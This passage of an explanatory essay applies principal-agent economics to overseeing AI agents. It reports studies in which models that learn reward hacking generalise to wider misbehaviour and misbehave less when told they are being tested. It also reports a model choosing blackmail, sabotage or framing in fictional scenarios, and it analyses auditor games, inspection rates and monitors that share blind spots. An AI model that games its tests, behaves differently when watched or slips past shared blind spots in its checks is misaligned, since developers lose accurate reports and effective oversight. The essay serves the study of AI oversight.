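They then tried to weaken that link before the reward training by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards, the model approved of reward hacking when asked, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. The method did work for an association the model didn't already have. After training on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more such judgements on moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that it is easier to add a link with documents than to override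 one, at least at the scale they tested.

This suggests that asking a model about its values may be an unreliable way to estimate gamma. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* suggests comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation instead. This is better, but fails if the model can tell when it is being evaluated. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their misbehaving models that it was in a test, its misbehaviour fell more than when they told it to behave well, though they stress that the samples were small.

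### Training the motive directly

If gamma can fall in training, developers may also be able to raise it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to raise it at Anthropic. Their main test put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of these harmful actions in 22% of cases.

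Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers rewrote the instructions used to generate the examples so that the assistant also explained its values and reasoning. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to have caused the larger reduction.

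In an even less similar set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like situations, with a rate of about 1%. The rate was 19% without the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave).

Training on situations close to the test improved the AI's test results but not its results in separate automated audits. In the principal-agent model, this corresponds mostly to raising the measured signal. Training on the advice conversations improved both sets of results, as a rise in gamma would.

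Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether later reinforcement learning would undo the improvement. They rewarded several versions of a smaller model for harmless behaviour, some of which had trained on documents about the constitution. The better-prepared versions kept their lead. This counts against a simple form of crowding out, in which any reward for good behaviour weakens the motive behind it. But these rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the training tasks encourage it.

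Other results support this. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved their behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training areas. The gains held up under adversarial pressure. If that reflects a change in motivation, reward increased gamma, which is the reverse of crowding out. Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less if it read documents about its intended behaviour before training on examples of it. This held for every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. By contrast, the documents failed in Jose and Stastny's experiment, where the later rewards taught the model to cheat.

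A model's gamma may vary between situations, however. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the sabotage test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in such cases the model partly stops acting in its trained character and instead behaves like the AIs in stories it was trained on. A developer that measures gamma in ordinary conversations could therefore overestimate it for unfamiliar work.

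### Does motivation make measurement more valuable?

A developer can reduce distortion by measuring more of what matters or by giving the model better motives. Wang and Huang claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the two are complements, so progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. They give an intuition for this but no proof.

They claim that the loss of true value, compared with the first best, has a positive cross-derivative with respect to the share of quality dimensions the evaluation misses and the agent's weight on reward (1 − γ). A positive sign means that missing a dimension does more damage when the agent cares more about reward. Better motivation therefore makes extra measurement less valuable, so the two are substitutes, which is the opposite of what they conclude.

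This is consistent with half of the paper's intuition, that motivation matters a great deal when the evaluation misses most dimensions, because nothing else makes the agent work on them. An agent that already wants to do the right thing would do most of the unmeasured work anyway, so wider measurement should add little for it, whereas the other half of the intuition is that wider measurement is especially valuable for such an agent. In the paper's model, if gamma is 1 the loss is zero whatever the evaluation covers.

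For example, suppose quality has four equally valuable dimensions, the reward for each measured dimension equals its true value, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then puts weight 1 on each measured dimension and γ on each unmeasured one.

| γ | Value with one dimension measured | Value with three measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 89% | 25 points |
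| 0.5 | 94% | 97% | 3 points |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% | Almost none |

In this model, measuring more dimensions can slightly lower the agent's output. With gamma at 0.7, measuring two dimensions instead of one lowers it from 98.6% to 98.5% of the achievable value. The agent's effort is uneven when only some dimensions earn a reward, and measuring a second one can make it more uneven.

Wang and Huang's advice that developers should plan training and evaluation together still holds after the correction. If the two are substitutes, the right amount of effort to put into one still depends on how much the other has achieved. The experiments on cheating also suggest a connection missing from their model. Tests that are hard to cheat prevent the training that seems to spread misbehaviour, so improving measurement may also improve the agent's later motivation.

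Gamma is hard to estimate, so a developer should also be slow to cut measurement just because the agent seems well motivated. In the example, a developer that believes gamma is 0.9 sees almost no reason to measure more than one dimension. If gamma is really 0.1, measuring only one loses a quarter of the achievable value.

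## How much checking is worth paying for?

So far the principal has taken the quality of the signal as given. In practice, the firm can improve the signal by running more tests on its coding agent's programs or by paying an engineer to read them, and it has to decide when more checking stops being worth the money.

### Buying a more precise signal

Let h = 1/σ² be the precision of the signal, so that a noise variance of 0.5 means a precision of 2. If each unit of precision costs k, oversight costs kh instead of the fixed sum in the basic model. A constant price per unit makes sense if the principal buys precision by repeating a check, because averaging twice as many independent readings halves the variance.

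The principal's payoff at the best beta was v²/(2c(1 + rcσ²)). Replacing σ² with 1/h and subtracting the oversight cost gives

Principal's payoff = v²h/(2c(h + rc)) − kh

One more unit of precision raises the first term by about v²r/(2(h + rc)²). The principal should keep buying until this gain has fallen to the price k, which happens at

h = v√(r/(2k)) − rc

If the result is negative, it should buy nothing. At the best precision, the best beta simplifies to v − c√(2rk), and the principal's payoff to β²/(2c). With v = 10, c = 1 and r = 2, the results are:

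| Price (k) | Precision (h) | Best beta | Spending on checks | Risk cost | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the price of checking is 25 or more, no amount of it is worth buying. The principal then has no signal to reward, so an agent with no motivation of its own does nothing.

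In every row of the table, spending on checks equals the risk cost. For a given beta, the risk cost is proportional to 1/h and the spending to h, so their sum is smallest when the two are equal. A principal that pays its agent more for bearing risk than it spends on checks should therefore check more. A lower price for checks can also increase spending on them. When the price falls from 16 to 4, the principal buys so much more precision that its spending rises from 8 to 12.

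Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in their 1992 textbook on the economics of organisations that strong incentives and close measurement go together. A precise signal makes a high beta less risky for the agent, and a high beta makes precision more valuable because it multiplies the noise in the agent's pay. Cutting the noise from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the risk cost by 1 when beta is 2 and by 16 when beta is 8.

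Gürtler uses this connection to explain why riskier jobs can come with stronger incentives, although the basic model predicts weaker ones. Suppose the firm can pay a lump sum of 20 to cut the noise to 0.125. If the noise starts at 0.5, the firm does better not to pay and sets beta at 5. If the noise starts at 2, paying raises the firm's payoff from 10 to 20, so it pays and sets beta at 8.

A developer training a model doesn't compensate it for risk, so r is zero and the formula gives a precision of zero. The developer's main reason to check is distortion, which greater precision doesn't reduce. In the earlier security example, a signal that gave security half its proper weight raised the surplus from 0.5 to 0.9, so the firm should pay up to 0.4 for that signal.

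If the agent's own motivation is 0.5, the same improvement is worth only 0.1. In a model where motivation varies between agents, Cordella and Cordella reach the stronger conclusion that a principal should introduce monitoring only if motivation is poor.

The principal also has to decide which tasks to check most closely. In a model by Li and Yang (2016), it can grade performance as finely as it likes, but finer grades cost more. It chooses how closely to monitor each task based on the agent's tendency to shirk there. Similarly, a firm would check its coding agent's work most closely on tasks where an easy trick can pass the tests.

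### Rare checks with heavy penalties

The firm can inspect fewer programs and still deter gaming if it raises the penalty. Suppose gaming saves the agent $10, and an inspection that always exposes it costs the firm $20. Inspecting every program, with a penalty of $10, is just enough to deter gaming and costs $20 per program. Inspecting one program in ten, with a penalty of $100, deters it equally well and costs an average of $2 per program. Inspecting one in a hundred, with a penalty of $1,000, lowers the average to 20 cents.

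The argument goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker reasoned that because crime and the fight against it are both costly, society should choose the punishment and the probability of conviction that together minimise its total loss. Catching offenders requires police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so it seems that society should catch very few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them.

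This reasoning must have limits, because otherwise it would always justify fewer checks and larger penalties. One limit is that offenders can't pay more than they own. Another is that someone who already faces ruin for a small offence has no reason to avoid a large one, or to admit to the small one.

An AI agent that owns nothing can't pay a fine, but the argument also works with rewards. Ezra and colleagues point out that a principal could inspect very rarely and pay only when it inspects and finds good work. In their earlier example, success is worth $100, careful work costs the agent $35 and an inspection costs $10. If the principal inspects one job in ten and pays $350 when it finds careful work, the agent works carefully and earns an average of $35 per job, while the principal keeps $64. If it inspects one job in a hundred and pays $3,500, it keeps $64.90, almost the first best of $65.

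*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* proves that no contract relying on costly random inspection is optimal, because the principal can always improve it by inspecting less often. The principal can halve the probability of inspection, double what it pays after an inspection, and adjust its other payments so that the agent's average pay for each action is unchanged. The agent then behaves as before, but the expected cost of inspection falls by half. The principal can repeat this step indefinitely, and its payoff approaches but never reaches what it would be if inspections were free.

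Saig and colleagues prove that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. The first is that an inspection can only lower the agent's pay, which suits cases where inspections mostly reveal faults. The second is that the principal can't commit to a probability of inspecting, so it inspects only if doing so is in its interest at the time. The contract must then make the principal indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so an inspection must save on average as much in payments as it costs.

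Ezra and colleagues use a version of the first restriction, in which the principal may only withhold a promised payment. In their example, they conclude that the principal should promise $35 and inspect three jobs in seven, which would leave it with about $60.71. These terms make careless work unprofitable, but they overlook an agent that does nothing, which the example assumes still succeeds one time in ten. That agent would earn $2 on average, while a careful one would earn nothing after costs. When the principal accounts for this, it does best to promise $37.50 and inspect one job in three. It then keeps about $59.17, which is still more than the $55 it would keep by inspecting every job.

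Risk aversion also limits how rare inspections can usefully be. As Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) note, a principal that offers very large bonuses with low probability has to compensate the agent for the risk. In the scheme that pays only after an inspection, inspecting every job costs the principal $45, including the agent's pay. This uses the basic model's formula for the cost of risk, with r = 0.001 per dollar. Inspecting one job in four costs about $39.60, but inspecting one in ten costs about $44.50, because the agent then needs $8.50 in compensation for the risk.

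During training, where rewards are free, the developer is constrained by how the algorithm learns rather than by bounded payments or risk aversion. Unlike a person, who can respond to a penalty on hearing of it, a training algorithm responds only to penalties it actually applies. If the developer inspects one output in a thousand instead of one in ten and makes the penalty a hundred times larger, the average penalty for gaming stays the same, but the variance of the penalty becomes about a hundred times as large. The algorithm then needs roughly a hundred times as many outputs to learn the average equally well, so the developer does about as many inspections as before.

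### Checking in two stages

Instead of choosing jobs to inspect at random, the principal can choose them based on a cheap check. In the contracts that Saig and colleagues study, an AI provider chooses which model to run, and the customer first sees a free, coarse signal, such as the length of the answer. The contract specifies which signals lead to a closer inspection and what the customer pays in each case, and payments can't be negative. The inspection gives a better measure of the result but, unlike inspection in the model by Ezra and colleagues, doesn't directly reveal what the provider did.

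The cost of inspection can cancel out the customer's entire gain from good work. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing, and the free signal is the same in both cases. The first best, which is the surplus from good work without inspection, is therefore 1. An inspection costs 1 and shows whether the work is good. To get good work, the customer has to inspect and pay the provider 1, which leaves it with zero, the same as if it neither inspected nor paid.

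In the basic model, a principal that couldn't charge a fee still kept half of the first best by offering the agent an equal share of the value. This customer can't do that because it can't see the value without paying for the inspection. With random inspection and unlimited payments, it would keep 0.99 by inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 for good work. Under either restriction, however, its payoff stays at zero.

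Random inspection can help under the restrictions when the free signal carries some information. In another of their examples, the customer has two checks, the first free and the second costing 1. Honest work costs the provider 1 and has a 60% chance of passing each check. The provider can also take one of two shortcuts that cost nothing. One has a 50% chance of passing the first check and a 60% chance of passing the second. The other has a 60% chance of passing the first and a 40% chance of passing the second. Without random inspection, the customer always runs the second check after a pass on the first, and pays about 16.7 if the work passes both.

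| Rule for the second check | How often, after a pass on the first | Customer's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No random inspection | Always | 6.6 |
| Inspection can only lower pay | 62.5% | 6.375 |
| No commitment to inspect | 52.5% | 6.315 |
| Random inspection without limits | As rarely as possible | Just above 6 |

The provider's pay averages about 6 under all four rules, so the rules differ only in how much the customer spends on inspection. Under the realistic rules, random inspection cuts that spending by at most about half, which is useful but far from Becker's nearly free deterrence.

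Saig and colleagues prove that finding a two-stage contract whose payoff is even within a fixed fraction of the best is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as many well-known scheduling and routing problems. In their proof, the provider has many possible shortcuts, and the customer can catch each one by inspecting after either of two signals. To save money, the customer has to find the smallest set of signals that catches every shortcut. This is equivalent to placing the fewest guards at junctions in a road network so that every road is watched, which is known to be hard.

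The problem is manageable when the provider has only a few options. It is also manageable when the two checks are independent, more expensive models are more likely to score higher, and the customer wants the most expensive one. In that second case, the best contract pays for just one combination of results. The hardness result therefore matters little to a customer worried about which of six models a provider is running. It matters more to a firm whose agent can cheat in many ways, because each way of cheating counts as a separate option.

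Saig and colleagues also calculated contracts from published test data. Their first case uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which evaluators compare each model's answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. Checking whether an answer was longer than 250 characters was free, while having a human inspect it cost $0.30. The customer gained $2 from an answer that beat GPT-4 Turbo's.

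The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. It inspects short answers, which make up 11% of GPT-4o's output, and pays $0.47 if they beat the reference. Under this contract, the provider prefers GPT-4o, and the customer gets $1.00 per answer, 14% more than from the best contract without selective inspection. On average, the customer spends about 3 cents per answer on inspection and 5 cents on payment. Each GPT-4o answer costs the provider less than half a cent to produce, so most of the payment is agency rent. Selective inspection kept its advantage when the researchers made inspection five times cheaper or more expensive. When they resampled the prompts, it was strictly better in about 90% of the samples, and the gains in those samples were mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

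These calculations assume that the provider chooses only which model to run, but it can also tell the model to be brief. If GPT-4o kept every answer under 250 characters and still beat the reference half the time, the provider would earn about 23 cents per answer instead of 5. The customer would have to inspect everything and would keep only about 47 cents. Answer length is a free signal only if the provider doesn't adjust it in response to the contract.

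The second case uses SWE-Bench, in which coding agents try to fix 500 reported software bugs. The six models' success rates ranged from 26% to GPT-5's 65%. GPT-5 mini managed 60% at about an eighth of GPT-5's cost, so a provider would be tempted to substitute it. The customer tests two of the agent's fixes and can then test eight more in a second round. When testing is cheap, the best contract calls for the second round if both fixes pass, which happens 42% of the time with GPT-5. When testing is more expensive, it calls for the second round only if both fail, which happens 12% of the time. At still higher prices, there is no second round. When a single test cost nearly as much as running GPT-5, the best design was 3 tests followed by 17. The calculation assumes that the customer always wants GPT-5, whatever the cost, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 is worth the cost of checking.

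### Several checks and shared blind spots

A firm can also combine different checks, such as hidden tests, a log of the agent's actions and a human review. Let s_k be the probability that check k exposes a false claim of success. If the checks are independent, the probability that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

Three independent checks that each catch 70% of false claims will together catch 97.3%. Su presents the share that every check misses, the product of the (1 − s_k) terms, as an upper bound on the rate of gaming. This bound shrinks quickly with each added check, so several mediocre checks can replace an excellent one. A check that catches half of all false claims for $1 is better value than one that catches 80% for $4, because four independent checks of the first kind would catch 94% for the same $4.

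The bound applies to undetected false claims as a share of all the claims an agent makes. Su's definition of the gaming rate could also be read as a share of the claims the firm accepts, which can be much higher. Suppose an agent fails at 80 of 100 tasks and claims success on all of them, and the checks miss a tenth of false claims. Eight false claims get through, which is within the bound. But the firm accepts only 28 claims, so 29% of the work it accepts is bad. The bound protects the firm less as the tasks get harder.

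The checks also need to fail independently. Suppose each check catches 80% of false claims, but one false claim in ten is of a kind that none of them can detect, perhaps because the same team wrote all the tests. Then no number of these checks can catch more than 90% of false claims.

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
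| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The first two columns of results start from the same figure, so a firm that measured each check separately wouldn't notice the difference between them. It would believe that five checks had nearly eliminated gaming when one false claim in ten still got through. The share may be even higher if the firm trains its agent against the gaming it catches, because the gaming that remains will increasingly be the kind it can't detect.

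Extra checks are also worth less when they overlap. When Saig and colleagues made the tests in their SWE-Bench case correlated, the cost of the best contract rose because a second round of tests gave the customer less new information. Su recommends reporting where checks are not independent, and notes that an agent able to influence which check it faces would undermine the bound.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect computing to keep lowering the cost of doing a task, while the cost of verifying it falls more slowly because verification takes human time and experience. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. In terms of the formula for precision, AI reviewers lower k only for the errors they can detect. A firm that responds to the lower price by raising beta, as the formula implies it should, would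 reward its agent more strongly for the errors no reviewer catches.

Whether a check is worth paying for also depends on what the rewards cost. Su simulated an agent that receives a bonus whenever it claims success. Checking every task and adding a small reward for long service raised real success from 55% to 63% and cut false claims from 33% to 15% of all claims. But the value produced per unit of resources fell from 7.1 to 5.1, because the firm also paid for checks on tasks that weren't worth much.

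In Su's full scheme, which chooses how much to check each task, removing all checks raised value per unit of resources by 14%. But when bonuses were counted as money spent, removing the checks lowered the firm's net gain by 9%, because the firm paid for more false claims. At least on this measure, a firm that pays an AI provider in cash therefore has more reason to check than a developer whose rewards are free. The simulation assumes that the agent responds to incentives, so these figures illustrate the accounting rather than the behaviour of real models.

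### When every firm checks more

One firm's checking can also affect other firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter, models an economy of identical firms that each give an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent values both the firm's profit and a proxy score. It can use the capacity for the firm's work or divert it to raising the score, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The number of human workers is fixed, and workers and useful AI services make each other more productive.

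Falling wages limit diversion in this economy. If agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful computation more profitable, so agents that care about profit divert less than they otherwise would. This works only if agents have some motivation to serve the firm, because an agent that cared only about its score wouldn't respond.

Diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's output. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so they divert more, which raises the risk further.

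Firms can pay for verification, which reduces the weight the agent puts on its score. If only one firm does this, wages don't change. If all firms do, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful computation then becomes less profitable, so agents resume some of their diversion. By Pinter's formulas, the rise in wages undoes about 6% of the reduction in diversion in the paper's numerical example, where agents divert 37% of capacity.

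Each owner therefore buys verification expecting a slightly larger effect than it gets. Without the risk of a common loss, people would be better off if all firms verified a little less. But when that risk exists, one firm's checks also help protect all the others, and owners ignore this benefit. In the example, it is about four times as large as the loss from higher wages, so firms verify too little, though other values could reverse this result.

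Moving money from AI capacity to verification is a safer improvement. Pinter shows that if all firms make a small shift of this kind from the levels they would choose for themselves, welfare rises whenever there is some risk of a common loss. Each firm gives up about as much capacity as the extra verification prevents its agent from diverting. Its useful output and total spending hardly change at first, but the risk falls. In the example, this raises welfare about twice as much as adding the same amount of verification without cutting capacity.

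Nobody knows how large these effects would be in a real economy. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with the risk of a common loss adding at most 0.13 percentage points. But the low level of diversion came mostly from the models' own guesses, so the exercise is weak evidence that firms need to check only a little.

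## Who gives the overseer a reason to look carefully?

Paying an engineer to check the coding agent's programs doesn't guarantee a careful check, because the engineer is also an agent whose effort the firm can't see. The same problem arises when one AI model audits another, because the auditor's developer has to reward it for something, and that reward affects how often it looks for errors.

### A game between a solver and an auditor

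Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game between two models in training. The solver either behaves or misbehaves, for example by giving a persuasive answer that is wrong. The auditor decides whether to audit the answer, and in the simplest version an audit always reveals the truth. Misbehaving gives the solver a private benefit, Ω (omega), which the model doesn't have to want. Training on human ratings can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance, and Ω measures how strongly it does so.

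Let x be the probability that the solver behaves and z the probability that the auditor audits. The payoffs are then:

Solver's payoff = reward for passing + (1 − x)(Ω − zD)

Auditor's payoff = z[(1 − x)B − xF − K]

D is the gap between the solver's reward for passing and its reward when an audit catches it. The auditor gains B for a catch, loses F for auditing a good answer (a false alarm), and loses K for carrying out an audit.

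Suppose Ω is 0.5 and the solver gets 1 for passing and −1 when caught, so D is 2. The auditor gets 1 for a catch, loses 0.6 for a false alarm, and loses 0.2 for every audit. If the auditor always audits, the solver does best to behave. But if the solver always behaves, the auditor only loses by auditing, so it stops. The solver then does best to misbehave, which makes auditing worthwhile again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

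The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent between its options:

z = Ω/D = 0.5/2 = 25%

x = (B − K)/(B + F) = 0.8/1.6 = 50%

If the auditor audits 25% of the time, misbehaving always gains the solver 0.5 but loses it 2 a quarter of the time, so its average net gain is zero. If the solver behaves well 50% of the time, an audit gains the auditor 1 half the time and loses it 0.6 the other half. Every audit also reduces the auditor's payoff by 0.2, so its average net gain from auditing is zero too.

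### Why a harsher penalty doesn't improve behaviour

The following table shows how the equilibrium changes when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Answers audited | Solver behaves | Bad answers that escape audit, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Solver gets −4 when caught | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| Ω falls to 0.25 | 12.5% | 50% | 44% |
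| Auditor gets 3 for a catch | 25% | 78% | 17% |

When the penalty first rises, the solver has good reason to behave. But audits then find fewer bad answers, so the auditor cuts back until misbehaving is just worth the risk again. In the end, the harsher penalty reduces auditing from 25% to 10%, while the solver produces as many bad answers as before, so more of them go undetected.

Likewise, if better training halves the temptation Ω, the auditor checks less and the solver misbehaves as often as before. In this game, only the auditor's payoffs change how often the solver misbehaves, so a developer who wants fewer bad answers should reward the auditor more for catching them, or reduce what it loses by auditing or raising a false alarm.

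The result is older than AI oversight. Melvin Dresher studied a game between an inspector and a possible violator in a 1962 report on arms control, and the political scientist George Tsebelis described the "paradox of penalties" around 1990. Agarwal and colleagues credit this literature and do not claim that the formula is new. In laboratory versions of the game, harsher punishment reduced inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. The formula therefore seems more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how large the problem will be.

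Gary Becker's argument for rare inspections and large fines assumes an inspector who keeps inspecting at the chosen rate even after offenders have stopped offending. An auditor that responds to rewards doesn't keep to that rate. A separate auditor can still be useful to a principal that can't commit to inspecting, because the auditor's rewards give it its own reason to inspect. However, adding an auditor also gives the solver someone to collude with.

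Rewards cost the developer nothing in training, so it might make B very large. If honest answers never fail an audit, a very large B pushes good behaviour towards 100%. But solvers make honest mistakes and verdicts are sometimes wrong, so suppose 5% of honest attempts get a bad verdict. With the other numbers unchanged, once B exceeds 15.4 the auditor does best to audit everything, even when the solver always tries to behave. The solver then behaves if the penalty is large enough, but the principal has to pay for an audit of every answer.

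### What happened when two coding models played the game

Agarwal and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with seven billion parameters. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The researchers also ran the standard tests for each problem, so they knew which programs were wrong.

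In the adaptive version, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards in each of 80 rounds. The solver trained for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, after which the controller measured the value to the principal and chose again. The controller was meant to keep the pair near the outcome the principal likes best, in which the solver behaves and the auditor rarely intervenes. That outcome isn't an equilibrium, but models in training adapt gradually, so changing the rewards might hold them close to it.

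| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, simple | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

These figures come from problems that the models hadn't trained on. The reduction came partly from abstaining. When the researchers forced the adaptively trained solver to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have skipped, compared with 58% overall, so it was skipping problems it was more likely to fail. Rewarding abstention wasn't enough to produce this selectivity, since a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining abstained 97.5% of the time.

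Midway through training under the detailed fixed rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the outcome the game predicts, since auditing stopped being worthwhile as the solver improved. That can only be part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's programs on new problems were still wrong at the end of training, leaving the auditor many errors to catch.

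The rewards themselves may be a simpler cause. The auditor got 1 for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, and got 0 for staying silent about a bad program. If one in three of its tests was invalid, it could at best break even. Once the auditor fell silent, the solver had no reason to abstain, because an uncaught error earned it 0.1, the same as abstaining. This still supports the broader point that the auditor's rewards can undermine the solver's.

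It is less clear that the controller's choices caused the improvement. Over the 80 rounds, it used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, which is close to rotating through them, and its final ratings of them were almost equal. None of the comparison runs picked rewards at random, so varying the rewards may have mattered more than choosing them well. Each variant also had only one training run.

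Most of the gain seems to come from training the solver. The principal's average value rose from −0.05 to 0.18 when the final solver replaced the untrained one, with the auditor still untrained. Replacing the untrained auditor with the final one raised it only to 0.21.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs on 56.75% of tasks, compared with 84% under the simple fixed rewards. But it produced less overall value for the principal because it abstained much more often. The principal values a caught error at 0.5 and an abstention at only 0.1, so abstaining loses value whenever the auditor would have caught the error. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the balance between answering and abstaining needs recalibrating when the problems change.

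### Reviewing what the auditor lets through

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard against an auditor that fails to flag errors. A judge, such as a human expert, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share, ρ (rho), of those it doesn't. The random selection is hidden from both models. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, the developer can penalise both models.

This makes penalties effective again, because the principal now fixes a minimum rate of review. If the auditor flags nothing and the judge is always right, the solver in the earlier example behaves only if ρ is above 25%. If D, the gap in the solver's rewards, rises from 2 to 50, a ρ just above 1% is enough.

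But very rare reviews make it harder to estimate how well the system is working. At a ρ of 1%, each unflagged answer that the judge reviews represents 100, so a few verdicts can change the estimate a lot. The paper doesn't report an experiment with this safeguard.

### Why better AI makes human reviewers more expensive

A human reviewer has much the same problem as the auditor, because there is little to find when the AI is usually right. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the result the human-AI contracting paradox.

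Suppose an AI errs with probability p, and checking its output costs the reviewer 1 and catches every error. The firm pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. A reviewer who doesn't check still gets the bonus with probability 1 − p, so checking raises the chance of a bonus only by p. The reviewer checks only if

p × bonus ≥ 1, so the bonus must be at least 1/p

At an error rate of 20% the firm has to offer 5, and at 1% it has to offer 100. It pays this on every task, because a careful reviewer's output is always correct. Of the 100, 1 covers the cost of checking and 99 is agency rent.

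The next table assumes that each error that gets through costs the firm 1,000.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for review | Expected loss without review | Cheaper choice | Firm's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 200 | Review | 5 |
| 5% | 20 | 50 | Review | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | No review | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | No review | 1 |

The firm is worse off with an AI that errs 1% of the time than with one that errs 20% of the time. At 1%, checking would cost the reviewer 1 and save the firm 10, but the firm goes without checking because it would have to pay 100 to get it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, Bastani and Cachon's research shows that firms may rationally delay adopting better AI, prefer a less reliable system, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. In the table, a good enough AI eventually makes the firm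 better off without any reviewer.

There is some evidence that people relax when the AI is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them assess résumés. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. This is consistent with the paradox, though trust in the AI could produce the same behaviour even if the recruiters weren't thinking about pay.

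The required bonus also depends on the reviewer's beliefs, because it has to be at least 1 divided by the error rate the reviewer expects. If the AI errs 1% of the time but the reviewer believes it errs 0.5% of the time, the firm has to offer at least 200 instead of 100. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect workers' effort as AI improves. It also cites an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan, which finds that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A reviewer who rarely checks sees few of the errors that would correct an overly favourable impression.

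Making the AI's errors more predictable, as Knowledge at Wharton recommends, can reduce the cost. Suppose the AI still errs 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the tasks. The error rate on those tasks is 10%, so a bonus of 10 is enough, and the firm pays it only on those tasks. Its average cost falls from 100 per task to 1.

### Can a cleverer bonus avoid the problem?

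Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if pay depends only on which outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves. This covers random spot checks, accuracy targets and comparisons with other reviewers. It also covers questions to which the firm already knows the answer, because the AI usually gets those right too. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the minimum grows in proportion to 1/p. For other pay rules, if the reviewer doesn't mind risk, their lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p grows 20-fold, but its logarithm grows less than 3-fold.

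The proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A firm that knows the error rate can pay less by offering a bonus only if a whole batch of tasks has no errors. With 500 tasks and an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who checks nothing has a 0.7% chance of an error-free batch. A bonus of about 503 for the batch is then enough, or roughly 1 per task instead of 100.

This has serious drawbacks in practice. The firm has to find out whether all 500 outputs are correct, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do. A conscientious reviewer who catches 90% of errors would still lose the whole bonus about 40% of the time. The batches also have to get larger as the AI improves, so the cost eventually rises without limit if the batch size is fixed.

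### Planting errors

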